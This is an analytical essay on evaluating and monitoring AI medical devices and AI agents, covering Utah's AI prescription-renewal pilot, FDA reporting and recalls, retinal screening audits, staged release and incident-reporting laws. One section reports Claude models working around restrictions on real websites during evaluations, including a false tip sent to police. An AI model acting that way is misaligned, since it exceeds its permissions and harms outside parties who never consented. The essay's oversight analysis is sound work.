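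The memorandum is less convincing on medical records. Doctronic can check what a pharmacy dispensed but usually not a patient's test results or doctors' notes. The office considered requiring access to those records but decided only to encourage it, because many patients have no regular doctor and a strict rule would exclude them. It reasoned that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, the office asks for a recent blood test from patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and says kidney function is relevant to metformin, which is also on the list. The office also concedes that full records help most with long-term conditions.

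Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one and that the AI office had formed a working group with the medical board. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service by then, or the state had kept it in phase one beyond that number. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The company's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. The agreement's first 12 months ran until late October, and it could be extended once by up to a year.

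### What 250 and 1,250 patients can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1.2%. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, the limit would fall to 0.24%. At that rate, a service renewing 100,000 prescriptions a year could still make 240 serious errors.

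These limits apply to the mix of drugs that patients happened to request. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, each drug will have fewer than two patients on average, and many will have none. Phase one might, for example, have ended without a single patient who took flecainide, which the state proposed removing after members of its medical and pharmacy boards had objected. Even if 12 of the 250 take a medicine that affects blood clotting, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate as high as 22%.

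Some harms also take longer to appear than the review allows. A doctor who reads the conversation a day later can see that the AI did not ask about bleeding, but slow kidney damage may appear months later in a blood test that nobody connects with the renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm of which it "becomes aware", so follow-up calls to patients after 30 and 90 days would make the safety record much more informative.

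In phase three, doctors would find rare errors slowly. Suppose the service handles 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. Doctors who review 10% of renewals would find one of these errors about every five months, and by then about ten patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. At 5%, it would take ten months and 20 patients. Reviewing more renewals of the riskiest drugs would help, for the same reason that enrichment helps in a trial.

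The pilot has no comparison group, so any benefit will be hard to show. Doctronic and the state both justify the pilot by the harm done when people stop taking their medicine, which the memorandum links to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The state planned to track whether patients refill on time. But people who seek out an online refill may be more conscientious than average, and the memorandum acknowledges that nobody knows how they differ from other patients. Wolf and colleagues solved this problem by randomising. Utah could do the same by offering the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to expire and comparing refills in the two groups six months later.

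### Reviewers who see the AI's advice first

The expert readers in the IDx-DR trial never saw the software's results, whereas the doctors in Utah review decisions the AI has already made and work for the company that wants to sell it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, warned the board about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to act independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the call for suspension, fears that doctors under pressure to work quickly will approve the AI's decisions without properly checking them.

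If reviewers miss some errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate has to rise. When doctors catch only half of the serious errors, 250 patients without a detected error put that limit at 2.4% instead of 1.2%. Doctors also judge each case from information that the AI gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, its summary will look complete, and the doctor will probably approve it. Similarly, the experts who graded the handheld camera's pictures could not see damage outside the frame.

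Doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another, which the state's slides present as a good sign. This would be stronger evidence if both doctors had judged the cases separately and without the AI's advice. But the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, and usually sided with the AI.

Better designs would take little extra effort in phase one, when a doctor has to look at every case anyway. Doctors could record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. For a random sample of cases, a doctor who does not work for Doctronic could phone the patient and take a fresh history to find out what the AI had failed to ask. The company could also insert invented cases with known errors, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the reviewers catch.

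The state could also measure automation bias directly by showing doctors the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases. Suppose they question 15% of renewals when they don't see the recommendation and 9% when they do. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take about 460 renewals in each half. Phase one is too small for this, but phase two, with about 720 recommended renewals, would have around a 70% chance of detecting it.

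### When a test reaches real websites

Before discussing a prescription, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI system, explain how it will use their data and give them a way to complain to the state. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. But a general-purpose agent can affect people who have not consented, even during testing.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of these websites belong to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After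 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other press reports, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was the right response, because the company had no way to ask the police, or anyone else affected, for permission. The drawback is that an agent that works only in copies of websites may recognise that it is in a test, and a copy may lack the slow pages and odd error messages of the original.

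Developers could test an agent in conditions between a sealed copy of the web and the open internet. The agent could read live pages while a filter holds every form, message and payment for a person to inspect. The filter would also need to screen links, since on some sites opening one cancels a subscription or confirms an order. Developers could also pay the owners of real websites to take part, and give the websites' staff a phone number to call if something goes wrong.

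### A staged release for an agent

The company could adapt Utah's phases for the invoice agent by giving it more freedom in steps and deciding beforehand what would stop the process.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Prepare payments that stay in the account | A clerk decides on each invoice first, then sees the agent's choice | 300 invoices with no serious error |
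| Two | Schedule payments, which the bank holds for 48 hours | A clerk checks each one during the delay | 1,000 invoices with fewer than four serious errors |
| Three | Pay up to $500 at once | A clerk checks a random 10%, and every payment to changed bank details | Permanent, until an error or a new version sends the agent back a stage |

In stage two, the company stops the agent if it makes at least four serious errors in 1,000 invoices. This threshold is based on the probability of stopping the agent at different error rates. If its true rate is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the company will stop it. If its true rate is 0.1%, the chance of stopping it unnecessarily is only 2%. Utah's agreement allows either side to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't specify when officials must do so. Some discretion is still necessary, because it was doctors who knew the drug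 who led the state to reconsider flecainide, and no error count would have done so.

The 48-hour delay makes review after the event worthwhile. In Utah's second phase, a doctor who spots a bad renewal the same day can still call the pharmacy, but a week later the patient may already have been taking the drug. Likewise, a clerk can cancel a payment that the bank is still holding, or restore a deleted file from a backup. An email to a customer or a tip to the police cannot be undone, so a person should approve such actions at every stage until separate evidence shows that the agent handles them well.

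The evidence for letting an agent act without approval has to come from the same kind of action. A thousand correct payments are almost no evidence of how the agent deletes records, just as a thousand renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence about blood thinners. A developer of a general-purpose agent could therefore grant permissions one at a time, each with its own count of supervised cases. Rare actions would take a long time to reach their count, and having to approve every deletion while payments went through automatically would irritate customers. But ordinary testing covers rare actions least, and approving a few of them by hand takes little work.

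Suppliers need protection at all three stages, because they never chose to deal with an agent. The company could tell them that software now handles their invoices, give them a person to contact, and promise to correct any wrong payment within a day. It should also count their complaints as errors under the stopping rule. Otherwise the agent could reach stage three with a clean record because the company counted only the mistakes that the agent's own users noticed.

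## Monitoring and retesting after release

A pivotal trial tests one version of a product over a few months. Afterwards, clinics buy new cameras, train new staff and see different patients, and the maker revises the software. Postmarket surveillance is the collection and review of data on a product's performance and harms after it goes on sale. For most devices, it depends on someone noticing and reporting a problem. That works badly for a diagnostic system, because a patient who receives a false negative usually has no reason to complain.

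### How harms reach the FDA

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Reporting duties depend on who finds the problem. The deadlines below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and, for manufacturers, from *Attachment C* of its guide for inspectors.

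| Who | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Deaths, to the FDA and the maker; serious injuries, to the maker | 10 working days |
| Doctor's office, individual professional or patient | Nothing, though they may report voluntarily | None |

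IDx-DR is labeled for use in primary care, and many of its users will fall into the last row. A family doctor who learns that the software missed a case has no legal duty to tell anyone.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA warns that nobody can use these reports alone to calculate how often a problem occurs, because many problems go unreported, nobody has verified that the device was at fault, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

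A maker that finds a defect can recall the product, which means correcting it or taking it off the market. A software recall may be just an update.

### Why a missed diagnosis seldom produces a report

If retinal software clears a patient who has retinopathy, the patient feels nothing and returns a year later, or never. If a specialist then finds the disease, it may have developed since the test, and the only way to find out is to regrade the old photographs. The specialist may not know that software examined the patient. IDx-DR's published sensitivity also implies that it misses about one case in eight, so a single miss is consistent with its label.

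If 10,000 patients use the software and 10% have the disease, it will miss about 126 of the 1,000 who have it. If a new camera lowers its sensitivity to 77%, it will miss 230. The 104 additional missed cases look just like the other 126, so the fault can be detected only by comparing many results with the patients' true diagnoses. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, using the example of software that gives every patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If only 30 in 100 patients have it, the software is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it.

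Babic and colleagues also describe a missed diagnosis that did lead to a report. In January 2019, HeartFlow's heart analysis gave a negative result for a patient who later developed serious chest pain. Doctors discovered the mistake after a new scan. The company reported an injury and traced the error to one of its human analysts. Early retinopathy has no symptom like chest pain that sends people back to hospital quickly.

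### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A system for identifying bacteria accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The four largest product categories in their table account for 776 reports, or 82%, so their statement that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports cannot be right. The reports are still very unevenly spread, and the makers with the most reports may simply be the most diligent about reporting.

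The reports also lack detail. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for devices in general. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not to blame.

Other counts vary with the devices and years researchers choose. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) on 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it examined. A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, at least 115 of which mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Device names and codes do not identify a product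 as AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), so researchers have to search for each one by hand.

Reuters also describes reports of problems with TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so. After the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events in about four years, and at least 10 patients were injured. Without usage figures, these counts don't show whether the rate of problems rose. If surgeons used the system ten times as often in the second period, the rate may hardly have changed. Integra LifeSciences, the current owner, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The FDA could test that claim much better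 if makers had to report the number of operations along with the number of problems.

The agency also has fewer experts to assess new AI devices. Reuters found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in 2025.

### Early recalls

Two studies have counted recalls of AI devices.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
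| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 79 of 182 recall events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance | The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43% of recall events occurred in the first year, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The share of recalled devices that failed within a year may differ, because one device can account for several recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 events.

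Both studies examined whether devices with less clinical evidence are recalled more often. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, with an interval of 1.6 to 4.7. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The evidence was much weaker after they adjusted for other device features. Devices with missing information about clinical studies then had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. A link is plausible, but these studies do not establish how strong it is.

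A low recall rate does not prove safety either. Ren and colleagues found recalls for only 2.1% of standalone software, the category closest to the retinal systems, compared with 12.1% of devices that combine software and hardware. A broken part is easier to notice than a wrong negative result. Ren and colleagues also searched two safety databases and found no matching entry in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so anyone relying on those databases would have had no warning about these devices before the recall.

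### Regrading a sample in India

In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (30 September 2025), the FDA asked the public which measures companies track after release, where their data come from and what should trigger a closer look. The FDA notes that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The document proposes no rules. Few makers seem to have much monitoring to describe, since *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models in health care had plans for surveillance after release.

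Hospitals already check human readers by having a second radiologist re-read some scans and discuss the discrepancies. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that this check disappears when no radiologist does the first reading. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

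Google's retinal system, the one its researchers had studied in Thailand, has had a check of this kind in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, describe the procedure:

1. About once a quarter, the researchers drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the system.
2. Three US ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, graded each image and discussed disagreements.
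3. The researchers kept the images on which all three reached a consensus and compared those grades with the software's.

The published results cover 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients screened between January 2019 and July 2023 at 45 sites run by Aravind Eye Hospitals. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The software graded four severe cases as moderate, but it also refers moderate cases, so it referred all 146 patients with severe disease. It did not refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease, a broader category that includes macular oedema.

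These are good results, and few other makers have published anything comparable. But zero misses among 146 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, and missing 2% of that many patients would mean missing roughly 450 people.

The design also favours the software in two ways. The researchers dropped images that the experts could not agree on, which were probably the hardest. The experts also read the same photographs as the software. Doing that in the trial of IDx-DR's handheld camera would have greatly inflated sensitivity.

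The sample is also too small to detect a sudden decline, because it contained only about eight patients with severe disease per quarter. If sensitivity had dropped from 97% to 87%, a quarter would still have had a one in three chance of passing with no misses. Brant and colleagues pooled all the quarters, so their results cannot show whether accuracy changed over the four and a half years. To detect a decline sooner, the programme could grade more images from groups where disease is common and reweight the results.

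Brant and colleagues, some of whom work for the companies that made the system, concede that the process is costly. They still recommend that every maker publish such data, and they are right, because the alternative is to rely on a database that hardly ever records a missed case.

### Trading evidence before release for monitoring afterwards

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the idea of accepting less certainty about generative AI devices at launch in exchange for more monitoring. Makers could then rerun the original benchmarks at intervals and have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

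That is true, but patients bear the consequences of every error until monitoring finds it, and the Indian figures suggest that this can take a long time. A company also has less reason to look hard for faults once the product is earning money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The exchange makes most sense for errors that are frequent, quick to notice and easy to reverse, and a missed case of retinopathy is none of these.

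### Approving changes in advance

Makers often update their software. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates. Ordinarily, a maker must file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance before releasing an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker make planned changes to its system without applying to the FDA again. In the original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the test each must pass, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any change that fits the description and passes its test. The founder of Innolitics has called this "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA's guidance requires makers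 to justify their reference standard and to keep the test data separate from development.

Such a plan suits a product whose maker can predict its next few versions, but it works much less well for a device built on another company's language model, because that company may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The FDA has asked for advice on this problem without proposing an answer. Innolitics suggests that device makers negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version, and that they rerun a standard test every night to catch any unannounced change.

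### IDx-DR version 2.3

Digital Diagnostics used the ordinary FDA clearance process when it replaced the part of IDx-DR that judges image quality. It applied in September 2021, and the FDA cleared the new version, 2.3, on 17 June 2022. The company ran the photographs from the 2017 trial through the new software and compared the results with the original ones, without running a new accuracy trial. Innolitics reproduces the comparison.

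| | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Got a result from the first photographs, without eye drops | 533 of 850 (62.7%) | 552 of 850 (64.9%) |
| Got a result from the final photographs | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.37%) | 171 of 195 (87.69%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.53%) | 553 of 614 (90.07%) |
| Sensitivity, with no result counted as an error | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |
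| Specificity, with no result counted as an error | 556 of 647 (85.9%) | 553 of 647 (85.5%) |

Because the rerun used the original trial's photographs, it needed only a computer rather than the ten clinics, 900 participants, certified photographers and reading centre that the trial had required. Using the same photographs also removes the chance differences between two groups of patients. In two separate trials of this size, those differences alone could change the result by one percentage point.

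The new version had higher sensitivity and specificity, even though it correctly flagged two fewer people with the disease and correctly cleared three fewer without it. Both figures rose because the usual calculation leaves out people who get no result, and the new version returned no result for ten more people. With everyone counted, both figures fell slightly. The differences are small enough to ignore, but they show how software can score higher by returning no result more often.

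The rerun was also limited because it used photographs taken with the old software. In the trial, clinic staff retook a photograph when that software rejected it and stopped when it accepted one. The new software would have rejected different photographs, so staff would have taken different ones. Some of the ten additional people without a result might have got one after another attempt. Others would have received their result from an earlier and perhaps worse photograph that the old software had rejected. OpenAI had the same problem when it replayed its agents' past work, because a new model may take a step that the old one never took. Digital Diagnostics partly addressed this by testing the updated program with people who had never used it, but that test measured whether they could take good photographs, not whether the diagnoses were right.

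The published summary also gives no limit on how much worse the new version could perform and still be acceptable. It concludes that the two versions are substantially equivalent, but readers have to judge for themselves whether a drop of one point, or of five, would have changed that conclusion.

### How a sealed test wears out

Rerunning a trial's images once, after the new version is finished, does little harm. It becomes a problem when the results influence the next version. The original IDx-DR missed 25 people in the trial. If engineers studied those 25 sets of photographs and adjusted the software until it caught ten of them, sensitivity would rise from 87% to 92%. Rerunning the same images could not show whether the software had become better at finding retinopathy in general or only in those ten people.

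Repeated use of a sealed test can inflate an agent's score even if the developer sees only the total. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% and the test has 400 tasks. Each revision changes the outcome on a tenth of the tasks at random, without making the agent any better. The developer keeps a revision if the score rises and discards it otherwise. After 20 revisions, the score will have climbed to about 66%, but the agent will still succeed on only 60% of new tasks.

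Abou Mrad and colleagues conclude that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases is not enough to prevent this. They would base release decisions on cases that were not used to choose the version, or on a protocol fixed in advance that limits how much developers learn from repeated tests. Under such a protocol, an outside organisation could tell the developer only whether a version passed.

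The best remedy is a supply of new cases. These are expensive to collect for retinal screening, because most of the people a company examines do not have the disease. But a monitoring programme produces new cases as a by-product. The Indian programme yielded about 250 newly graded images a quarter, which the makers could have kept out of development until the next version was ready to test.

### Incident-reporting laws for AI developers

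AI developers do not have to report malfunctions of general-purpose models the way device makers do, but legislators have begun to require reports of the worst incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of its files; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
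| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

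California's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The European definition is much broader and could cover one death.

Device makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence could cause serious injury. Of the AI rules in the table, only California's clause on deception, and any New York equivalent, clearly covers a near miss. Probably none of these AI rules would have required Anthropic to report the false murder tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. The public learned of it because the company published an account. A rule closer to the medical one would require a report whenever an agent gets around a restriction and could have caused serious harm by doing so.

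The public can also see less about AI incidents than about medical device incidents. MAUDE has faults, but anyone can search it. California keeps developers' reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Volunteers fill some of the gap with collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories and so favours incidents that interest journalists. Neither this database nor MAUDE can be used to calculate how often incidents occur.

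### What usage logs can and cannot reveal

Agent developers have a large advantage over device makers when the agent runs on their own computers, because they can record every instruction, action and response. If a customer complains that the agent paid an invoice twice, the developer can search millions of runs for other double payments and divide the count by the number of invoices. The search may take an afternoon, and it gives an error rate, which can't be calculated from MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problem reports. The maker of a retinal system can also search its stored photographs, but it can't identify missed disease until experts grade them again.

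With a steady stream of checked cases, a company can also detect a decline quickly. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest a cumulative sum chart, a method that surgeons already use to follow their results. Suppose clerks check 100 randomly chosen invoices a week and normally find one error. Each week the company updates a running total:

new total = old total + errors this week − 2, but never less than 0

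Each week, the monitor adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 2, with a minimum total of 0. A total of 4 triggers an investigation. Five weeks with 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3 errors give totals of 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no single week stood out. If the error rate triples, the alarm takes about four and a half weeks on average to go off. If the rate stays the same, a false alarm occurs about once in ten years.

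Logs help much less when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. The record of a payment looks the same whether the money reached the supplier or a fraudster who had changed the bank details. The supplier knows the money never came, but probably doesn't know that an agent sent it or which company made the agent. An agent's messages could include a contact address for complaints, and the developer could match each complaint to the log.

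Privacy restricts what developers may read. Under some business contracts, the developer keeps no record of the customer's work, and OpenAI replayed conversations only from users who had allowed it. Hospitals, law firms and banks are the customers most likely to insist on such terms, so developers have the fewest records where a mistake could do the most damage. Those customers would have to do the monitoring themselves, as Aravind's hospitals did with outside graders, and the contract could require them to report serious errors to the developer.

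The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no logs of its use and cannot recall it. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it within minutes, far faster than any manufacturer can collect a device from clinics, but downloaded copies keep working. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that a change should require more evidence the more harm it could do, the more people it reaches and the harder it is to reverse. By that standard, an open-weight release needs more testing beforehand than the same model offered through a company's own service, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after finding a problem.

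### Models that change faster than trials

The IDx-DR trial enrolled patients for about six months, and the FDA made its decision 15 months after the first patient enrolled. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and two successors had come out by November. If a trial of that model had started in June and enrolled for six months, most customers would have replaced the model before the results were ready.

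Retesting an agent can take less time than this comparison suggests. The eye trial was slow because 900 people had to come to a clinic. The invoice agent described earlier can work through its 710 test invoices in a day. Preparing the answer key takes about three weeks if two accountants each spend ten minutes on every invoice. But they can finish it before the new model arrives, because the correct payments do not depend on the model. Harms that take time to appear cannot be measured faster. If suppliers usually dispute a payment within 60 days, testers have to wait that long to count the disputes.

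Retesting everything after every small change would still waste effort, so the amount of testing should depend on the change. Device makers can often tell from the design how much to retest. For example, Digital Diagnostics replaced the component that assesses image quality, which is separate from the one that detects disease. A language model isn't divided into separate components like these, and a small edit can have large effects, as the written confirmation policy did in OpenAI's simulated offices. A company therefore cannot use the length of an edit to decide how much to retest, but it can measure the edit's effect with little effort and decide from that.

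| Change to the invoice agent | Retest |
|---|---|
| New wording in its instructions | Run 300 past invoices through both versions and examine every difference |
| New model, same permissions | Repeat the full preregistered test on new invoices, then have clerks check every payment again for a while |
| New permission, such as deleting records | Treat it as a new claim, with its own cases and its own period of supervision |
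| Unannounced change by the model's supplier | Return to the last tested version until the full test is complete |

If none of the 300 results in the first row changes, the true share of changed results is probably below 1%. An agent may give different answers to the same invoice on different days, so the company should run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary. The company can use past invoices for this comparison even if it has used them many times before, as long as it does not quote the score as a measure of accuracy.

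If each version is compared only with the one before and may be two points worse, the fifth update can be ten points worse than the product that passed the original trial without failing any comparison. The 510(k) route carries the same risk, because a maker can cite its own latest version as the predicate. Holding each version to the original pass marks as well protects against this. IDx-DR 2.3 meets those marks on the old images. With every missing result counted as an error, its lower confidence bounds are 78.5% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, above the 75% and 77.5% that the first version had to beat in 2017.
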